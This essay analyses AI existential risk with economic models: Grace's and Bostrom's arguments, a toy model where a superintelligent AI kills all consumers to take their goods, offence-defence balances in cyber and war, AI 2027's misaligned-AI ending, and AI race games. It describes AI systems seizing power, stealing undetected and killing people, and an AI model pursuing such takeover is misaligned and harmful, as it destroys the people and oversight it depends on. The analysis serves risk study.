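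Law and ownership matter most in the step about control. Grace argues that people owe their power mainly to the society around them and much less to their own intelligence. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on board. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would also depend on what society let it do. Suppose two countries run the same system on the same work, but one lets the system own property and keep its wages, while the other gives everything it earns to its owner. Only in the first country do AI systems have an obvious way to slowly buy power. The difference matters less as the systems become more capable, because a system that can steal money without getting caught doesn't need a legal right to own it.

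Grace also reruns the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from ours, and they can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One can answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are not clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument should then mention these things. I think the missing premise is about technology. If AI systems are more dangerous than companies, it is probably because they need no human staff who might refuse an order.

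### Naming the social condition separately

The basic case leaves its assumptions about wages and property unstated, so Grace had to spell them out. Such omissions are common in academic work too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions required for the futures they described. The review covers only papers in two academic databases, so its finding may not apply to reports and blog posts, where Carlsmith and Grace discuss incentives at length.

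In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the social condition openly. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

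The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. Two are mostly assumptions about institutions. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. The third is about preferences. People's motives vary widely, many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

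Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and only two of them are claims about incentives.

| Type | Example | What the technology does | Is it a claim about incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Lets almost anyone destroy a city | No. It needs only a few people with very unusual motives. |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Lets a state destroy its rival and survive | Yes. Ordinary leaders would have reason to attack. |
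| 2b | Worse global warming | Makes everyday activities add up to disaster | Yes. Very many people would have reason to carry on. |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Destroys the world through a hidden physical effect | No. Even well-coordinated people would go ahead, wrongly believing the benefits worth the risk. |

In Bostrom's easy-nukes example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. The number of attackers is the number of people able to make a bomb multiplied by the share who would use one. If ten million people could and one in 100,000 would, a hundred people would each attack a city. Bostrom then changes the technology but keeps people's motives the same. If a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilisation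 would probably fall within a few years.

A safe first strike is dangerous because it changes incentives. Bostrom imagines that navies could easily track missile submarines and that nobody could detect a launch, so whichever side struck first would escape retaliation. In the village with the watchman, Ada did better to hold back as long as she thought Ben was more likely than not to do the same. If a new weapon raised a lone raider's payoff from 2 to 2.9, she would need to be 91% sure that he would hold back, even though both would still prefer peace. If the payoff rose above 3, she would do better to raid even if she were certain he would hold back.

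Global warming could turn out better or worse without any change in how the climate works. If clean energy were cheap, people would stop burning fuel out of self-interest. A high enough worldwide carbon tax would have much the same effect, but it would take a government or an agreement to collect it.

One of Bostrom's examples changes type when the politics change, even though the physics stays the same. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to rule it out. They would presumably have waited if they had no rival, but might have gone ahead if they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts a disaster of this kind as type 2a, because the rivalry caused it. It would be type 0 if everyone would have taken the gamble even without a rival.

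Bostrom defines "technology" more broadly than economists do, including institutional designs and even ideologies, so a new way of organising a government could be a black ball. The remedies are easier to classify. Restricting invention changes the technology, altering people's motives changes preferences, and stronger policing and global governance change institutions. Bostrom thinks the first two hold limited promise and puts more weight on policing and governance. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns about the dangers of relying too much on governance. Evidence about weapons could settle the first doubt, but not the question of how a powerful world government would behave.

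### Cowen's challenge and a reply

Bostrom's typology explains when people would have reason to do terrible things, but it doesn't derive their choices from stated payoffs. The economist Tyler Cowen has complained about this gap in the case for AI risk. In an interview on the podcast EconTalk, which he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he said that after some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He also argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power.

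That was an overstatement, because Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft had modelled existential risk from technology in general, and game theorists had modelled races to build AI. But such models mostly assumed the danger without explaining why an AI system would turn on people. Cowen's complaint also doesn't depend on believing that AI will stay weak. According to the Cato Institute, he has signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

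A blog post, *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, responds to the challenge with a model that starts from a standard textbook market with *n* consumers and *m* goods. Consumer *i* starts with an amount *e*ᵢⱼ of good *j* and always wants more of every good. Consumers buy the bundle they like best among those they can afford at the given prices. The market is in equilibrium when the total amount of each good that consumers choose equals the total that exists.

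The post then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it one extra choice, *k*, before trading starts. If *k* = 0, it trades like everyone else. If *k* = 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their goods, so that it ends up with

*e*₁ⱼ + *e*₂ⱼ + … + *e*ₙⱼ

of every good *j*. The theorem is that an equilibrium with *k* = 1 always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is short. By killing everyone, the AI gets all there is of everything, and trade can never give it more than that.

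A small example shows how much more an AI could gain by killing a human than by trading with them. Suppose the AI has 9 apples and 1 loaf, the human has 1 apple and 9 loaves, and each scores an outcome by the square root of apples times loaves. If they trade, each can end up with 5 of both and a score of 5, whereas if the AI kills the human and takes the human's food, it has 10 of both and a score of 10.

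The proof doesn't require consumer 1 to be a machine. A human baker with the same preferences and power would also kill everyone. As the post points out, economists don't usually get this result because their market models assume that nobody can take other people's property by force. The post's most useful point is that this is an assumption about institutions, and someone has to explain why it would still hold for a very powerful AI.

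The model assumes that the AI can kill everyone with no loss to itself and no chance of failure, which leaves out most of what people disagree about. If a failed attack left it with nothing, the AI in the example would attack only if its chance of success were above one half. The post's reply is that AI systems could gain a huge technological advantage by running many copies of themselves, and that several AIs would find a way to cooperate and divide the gains. The claim about cooperation is itself an equilibrium claim, but the model has only one AI.

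The model also leaves out production, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Suppose the apples and loaves in the example are what the AI and the human each produce in a day, they spoil overnight, and the AI cannot do the human's share of the work. An AI that kills the human scores 10 on the first day and 3 on every later day, when it has only its own 9 apples and 1 loaf. An AI that trades scores 5 every day. After four days, the AI that trades is ahead by 20 to 19. If the AI could do the human's work just as well, it would score 10 every day after killing the human, and killing would again give the higher total. So the result depends on whether machines can replace human labour, a technological premise that the original model did not need to include.

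The model also takes the AI's goals as given, although developers have some influence over them. The post is optimistic about giving an AI goals that it can fully satisfy without violence, but warns that AIs without such limits would outcompete it. That may be right, but it is a forecast about which systems people would choose to deploy, and would need its own model.

### Technology problems and capitalism problems

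Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier make a similar distinction for a different purpose. In an essay published on Schneier on Security, they separate AI's technological problems from those caused by incentives in a capitalist system. They imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time with patients, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Sanders and Schneier say the outcome depends on market incentives, not on technology.

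"AI will let clinics fire most of their doctors" is a mixed premise because managers choose whether to fire doctors, but the technology limits how many they can fire. One doctor can see five times as many patients in the same hours only if an AI assistant cuts the time per patient by four fifths. If it cuts the time by only a tenth, a clinic with five doctors cannot fire four of them and still see the same number of patients.

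Sanders and Schneier sort problems by their causes, while an economist sorts the claims in an argument by what would support them, so the two classifications can differ. Sanders and Schneier list flattery among the technological problems that developers have neglected, but the forecast that it will continue is, as we saw, an equilibrium claim. Their other category is also narrower than equilibrium, because it leaves out dangers that don't depend on private companies. Bostrom's safe first strike, for example, involves governments and armies, and would be just as dangerous between two countries with no private companies.

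The biggest difference concerns remedies. Sanders and Schneier object that proposals to pause AI research treat social problems as technological ones, and they prefer taxes, antitrust enforcement and public AI projects such as Switzerland's Apertus model. But a problem that comes from incentives can sometimes have a technological solution. Hard-to-find submarines, for example, made a nuclear first strike less attractive without changing what either superpower wanted.

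## Is the balance between attack and defence a fact about technology?

Political scientists would say that hard-to-find submarines shifted the *offence-defence balance*, which is roughly how easy attack is relative to defence. Many forecasts about AI rest on a claim about this balance, such as "AI favours hackers" or "AI will make it easier to start a pandemic than to stop one". Whether these are claims about technology depends on what the speaker means by the balance, because several well-known definitions include people's choices.

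### What different authors put into the balance

Robert Jervis gave the concept its modern form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This definition covers two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. Most later authors keep only the first question.

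Jervis also showed that what people believe about the balance can matter more than the balance itself. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century convinced European governments that attackers win short wars with few losses. So before 1914 they armed fast, signed up allies in advance and planned to strike early. But when war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. A forecaster who knew exactly what the weapons of 1914 could do, but not what governments believed about them, would therefore have predicted the generals' actions poorly.

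*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examines railways, the improvements in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. It concludes that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If that is right, the balance can be a real fact about technology and still be of little use for predicting when wars start. But four cases is a small sample, and all concern wars between states, which are far rarer and more destructive than the cyberattacks people now worry about.

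In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance more precisely as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to win, the balance is 3 to 1. They assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible, and they treat differences in military skill separately. This stops an analyst from blaming the technology when a badly led army loses. But the analyst still has to work out the best use of the forces, and each side's best plan depends on the other's. Applying the definition therefore requires finding an equilibrium in how the two sides would fight, but not forecasting whether they will fight.

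Other definitions are much broader. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts military doctrine, social structure and alliances as well as weapons and geography. If a small country joins a strong alliance, Van Evera's balance shifts towards defence even though nobody has a new weapon. This may be the better definition for predicting wars, but we cannot use it to work out how much of a peaceful period to credit to technology. Van Evera also uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, since conquering is almost never easier than defending. Readers who think it means that attack is easier than defence will take such claims to be much stronger than they are.

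*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. Both costs depend heavily on how well organisations manage complicated systems. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment machinery. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of the attackers' expense was intelligence work, because engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run such machinery by word of mouth and never store it on a computer.

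Both sides valued the Iranian programme at far more than they spent, so Slayton warns that a determined attacker might pay such a price again. Slayton therefore argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer article behind the brief, that a measurement of the balance has to include value as well as cost. Value depends on what people want, so two pairs of countries with identical computers and hackers could have different balances by this definition. Slayton accepts this and says the balance makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

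| Definition of the balance | What it depends on | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jervis: dollars of defence needed to offset a dollar of attack | Weapons, geography and prices | Mostly technological |
| Glaser and Kaufmann: cost ratio when both sides fight as well as they can | The same, plus the best tactics for each side | Technological, with an equilibrium about tactics inside it |
| Van Evera: ease of conquest | Also doctrine, social structure and alliances | Mixed |
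| Slayton: net benefit of attacking relative to defending | Also skill, organisation and what each side wants | Mixed |

Even an argument that starts from a narrow definition of the balance can mix claims about technology with forecasts about people. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's ideas to drones in the Taiwan Strait. They argue that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by raising an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies, if Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. The claim that drones favour Taiwan is therefore partly a forecast of what Taiwan's government will do.

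### A contest over one asset

A small model shows how far behaviour can drift from the technology behind it. An attacker spends *a* trying to take an asset, and a defender spends *d* protecting it. The attack succeeds with probability

*θa* / (*θa* + *d*)

Here *θ* (theta) measures how much a dollar of attack counts relative to a dollar of defence. If *θ* is 3, one dollar of attack offsets three dollars of defence. *θ* is the model's given fact about technology. Both sides value the asset at *V*, which is a fact about what they want, and they choose their budgets at the same time, which is a rule of the game.

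The attacker's average gain is *V* times the chance of success, minus *a*. The defender's is *V* times the chance that the attack fails, minus *d*. Each side raises its budget until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

attacker: *Vθd* / (*θa* + *d*)² = 1

defender: *Vθa* / (*θa* + *d*)² = 1

Both lines can hold only if *a* equals *d*, so the two sides spend the same amount whatever *θ* is. Putting *a* in place of *d* gives the equilibrium:

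*a* = *d* = *θV* / (1 + *θ*)²

The attack then succeeds with probability *θ* / (1 + *θ*). When *θ* is 1, each side spends *V*/4 and half of attacks succeed. When *θ* is 3, each side spends 3*V*/16 and three quarters of attacks succeed. The table gives the figures for an asset worth $16 million.

| | *θ* = 1/3 | *θ* = 1 | *θ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side spends | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million |
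| Attacks that succeed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Attacker's average gain | $1 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| Defender's average gain | $9 million | $4 million | $1 million |

Attackers have become three times as effective, yet they spend a quarter less. An extra dollar affects the outcome most when the contest is even, and this one has become lopsided. The attacker can win comfortably with less, and the defender gets so little for each dollar that it spends less too. If *θ* were 99, each side would spend about $158,000. Someone who saw only those small budgets might conclude that the threat had gone away, even though 99% of attacks would succeed.

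An observer who saw spending fall from $4 million to $3 million could not tell which side the new technology had helped, because the budgets are the same when *θ* is 3 as when it is one third. The success rate depends on what each side has at stake as well as on the technology. Suppose a hospital's records are worth $48 million to the hospital and $16 million to the criminals who want to hold them to ransom. With *θ* at 3, the criminals spend $4 million and the hospital spends $12 million. Half of attacks succeed, the same as in the even contest with *θ* at 1, because the hospital's bigger budget makes up for its worse technology.

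To calculate *θ*, an observer needs the success rate and both budgets, because *θ* equals the number of successes per failure multiplied by *d*/*a*. But attackers rarely publish what they spend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million.

Counting victims has similar problems. A blog post, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, uses the example of presidential assassinations. Nineteenth-century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close. An accurate rifle lets someone shoot from half a kilometre away, but the post argues that it would be a mistake to predict a large rise in assassinations, because bodyguards adapt too. The better rifle may then lead to closed streets and armoured cars rather than more assassinations. *Thoughts on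 “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* similarly points out that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, in response to a graph of those deaths over the centuries that some had found reassuring.

Making attack easier also doesn't always leave everyone worse off. In the contest, the sides waste the most money when evenly matched. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe find a similar pattern in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, where states choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack is much easier, war is likely, but it tends to be short and cheap. States do worst when neither is much easier, because they spend heavily on deterring each other and the wars that still happen are large. This result is little comfort about engineered pandemics, which could be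 both easy to start and enormously destructive.

### When both sides get more of everything

In the contest above, only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so the attacker's chances stay the same if both sides double their spending. This is an unstated assumption in many definitions of the balance. Under these definitions, if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

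Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance between attack and defence often changes when both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. If a country builds a wall along half its border, the wall is nearly useless because an attacker will go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as good. The Maginot Line covered only part of France's eastern frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

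They apply the same idea to software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, the defender finds and fixes *D* of them, and both search at random. On average the attacker ends up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. The results for a program with 100 flaws look like this when both sides are equally good at searching:

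| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, almost every flaw the attacker finds is new to the defender, so better searching on both sides helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

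Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a land invasion gives the same pattern. Ten points on a border are open to attack, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender spreads out evenly and the attacker concentrates, which they prove is an equilibrium. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, faces a tenth of a unit there, and gets four fifths of its force through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender can put half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. In the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used disinformation to keep German forces spread along the coast. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could more comfortably have defended every beach they considered plausible.

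Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee the pattern: a defender who fully covers a route can stop an attack there; with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route; at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly covered route; and the attack as a whole fails only if it fails on every route.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every route, because thousands of interceptors would get in each other's way. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss. Five missiles get through if ten arrive, and five hundred get through if a thousand arrive, so growth on both sides helps only the attacker. Swarms of defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as far from certain.

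AI can make it easier for everyone to find flaws, which in this model means moving down the table. That would help attackers first and defenders later, but two things could change the timing. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

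The model is about technology in the sense that it gives the outcome for any pair of investments in attack and defence, whoever makes them. It takes both investments as given, so it does not predict that defenders will invest.

### Defenders who do not defend

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many defenders will not use the AI tools available to them. They distinguish leading technology companies, which spend heavily on security and quickly adopt new methods, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. Even if AI makes a defender's tools ten times as good, the defender finds no flaws if nobody uses them. Suppose an attacker can find 90% of the flaws in a program that has 100. If the defender has fixed none, the attacker can use 90, but if the defender has already found and fixed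 90, the attacker can use only 9.

Murphy and Stone cite British government figures suggesting that such organisations are common. Only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These figures measure what defenders choose to do, not what defensive technology could achieve.

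Neglecting security may even have made sense. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $10,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, and the hacker can expect to make $6,000 from it. The firm is safe with hardly any defences, because an attacker would lose money. If AI cuts the hacker's cost to $2,000, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's software is no weaker. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks for this reason. They also expect AI to help attackers exploit flaws sooner, so that matching today's best defenders would no longer be enough.

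Murphy and Stone's forecast is an equilibrium claim, and its weak point is its assumption about how defenders will respond. Firms could invest in security as soon as they see the danger, but Murphy and Stone think most will wait until they have suffered substantial damage, since companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after an attack. Small firms get some protection from the large companies whose devices and cloud services they use, though many run home-made software that nobody else will fix. A company rarely has to pay for the losses its customers suffer when hackers steal their data. A law that made it pay would give it a reason to invest earlier, even if the technology stayed the same.

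### What the recent evidence measures

In a study of AI and cyber conflict, Lohn collects nine arguments that such conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 other claims about its character, and considers how AI might affect each of them. The study does not measure capability or outcomes. Lohn lists 44 expected effects, calls them preliminary and uncertain, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

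Sorting Lohn's arguments by kind helps explain why. Some are about technology, such as defenders' ability to observe their own networks. Others are about institutions, such as defenders' greater bureaucracy and attackers' lack of legitimacy. AI might write a security update in a minute, but a hospital might still take a month to approve it. Lohn also notes that people use "the balance" to mean the expense of attack and defence, the damage done, the power to coerce or inconvenience, and AI could push these in different directions.

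The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contains evidence of both capability and use. On capability, it says AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since the report came out in February 2026. On use, it says security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. This shows that attackers find the tools worth using, but not how many more attacks succeed or how many defenders use the same tools.

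A sharp rise in successful attacks would not by itself show that AI had made attack stronger than defence. Suppose a security agency recorded such a rise, but found that routine precautions, such as installing software updates promptly, would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. The rise would then fit Murphy and Stone's account, in which attacks become cheap while many organisations leave known flaws unfixed. Firms could reverse much of the rise with methods they already have.

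If the attackers had instead beaten firms that took every routine precaution, the technology would be a more likely explanation. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to know both how many victims there were and how well they had defended themselves.

### Does AI 2027 leave out the defence?

The same question divides readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race ahead and hand more and more control to AI systems whose goals nobody has managed to set correctly. By 2030 these systems no longer need people, and they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

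In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers of destruction while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing within a few years. He argues that a civilisation with medicine that good should also be able to filter its air, kill germs with ultraviolet light, detect infections at once and produce new vaccines quickly. He makes similar arguments about computer security and about AI systems that manipulate people.

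The point that AI could also improve defences is hard to dismiss, because a forecaster who expects AI to transform biology cannot apply that expectation only to weapons. But air filters protect people only if somebody chooses to pay for them and install them in time. Britain's record on software updates is not encouraging, since most businesses had no policy of installing them within two weeks even though they are usually free. However, a government that had watched AI transform medicine would have far more reason to fear an engineered plague than a small firm has had to fear hackers.

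One of Buterin's proposals is that individuals should have their own AI systems that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied on the online forum LessWrong that in this ending of the scenario, nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

If Kokotajlo is right about that, better defensive technology does not help much, because the AI systems that design the vaccines and run the air filters are on the attacker's side. An attack on a given asset would succeed however much the defender had spent, even if a dollar of defence could offset many dollars of attack. So the two could agree about biology and still disagree about the ending. They disagree about whether anyone will have trustworthy AI by then, which is mainly an engineering question, and about whether governments would hand over their defences without it.

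## Does a powerful and risky technology make a race unavoidable?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China both keep developing a technology that could kill everyone, largely because each fears falling behind. Some writers think any technology this powerful will lead to such a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher). How much a few months' lead matters depends largely on the technology, but whether an agreement would hold also depends on what the two governments want, how much each can see of what the other is doing, and how much each fears a disaster.

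### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

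A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The number *µ* is a technological primitive, because it measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, whereas hostility is a preference. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if *µ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a fully careful one however large the gap in their skill.

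Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. They are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

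*es*/*µ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams choose lower safety. If both capabilities are public, the teams' choices depend on the gap in capability, *Δ* (delta). The weaker team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. It then expects a payoff of *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at *Δ*/*e*. With *e* at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's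 AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when *e* is 1:

| *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

As one would expect, the risk falls as skill becomes more important. Surprisingly, the risk never falls, and usually rises, as teams learn more, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as an information hazard.

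Lower hostility makes the race safer. With *µ* at 1, halving *e* cuts the three risks to 0%, 56% and 42%, so knowing both capabilities is now safer than knowing only one's own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risks are 80%, 83% and 83%. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak, careless winner. With *µ* at 6 and *e* at one half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%.

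### When it helps to know about a rival

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state with score *k*₁ beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

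Luck can reverse the finding about information, even between very hostile states. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private in a highly decisive race, but safer in a less decisive one. In an example with *e* at 0.9, the order switches when *m* is 6. States that learn they are level with each other cut corners only if a slightly higher score is likely to win them the race, so they quickly become more careful when luck plays a large part. States that know only their own capability respond to luck much more slowly. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

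So whether AI developers should disclose what their systems can do depends partly on how predictably effort turns into results, which is mostly a fact about the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of disclosure with Soviet rockets. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik intensified competition, because it showed the Americans that a close rival was slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

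Two other papers by Trager and co-authors look at the state that is behind, the laggard. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a sometimes self-enforcing bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

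### Three games from one race

These models let teams choose any level of safety. Governments often face a cruder choice, which a payoff table can show. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A steady country competing with an accelerating one finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both incur an expected loss *c* from the extra danger.

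The report gives these values only as letters, so I have chosen some numbers. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. A disaster would be worth −20 to each country, and accelerating creates a 5% chance of one, so *c* is 1. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1, or 7.

| **5% risk** | China steady | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US steady** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
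| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the raiding game without the watchman. Both countries accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6.

Now let the risk be 15%, so that *c* is 3:

| **15% risk** | China steady | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US steady** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country now prefers a steady pace if it expects the other to keep one, but still prefers to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. In general, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before counting the danger. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

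The same shift can happen with the technology unchanged. If the risk were again 5%, but the two countries had a binding agreement to share the benefits, the winner might get 7.5 and the other 4.5. A country that accelerated alone would then expect 5.75, which is less than the 6 it gets if both stay steady, so the Prisoner's Dilemma would become a stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, and they point out that the game would change if this were false. Suppose the risk is 5% if one country accelerates and 25% if both do:

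| **5% or 25% risk** | China steady | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US steady** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

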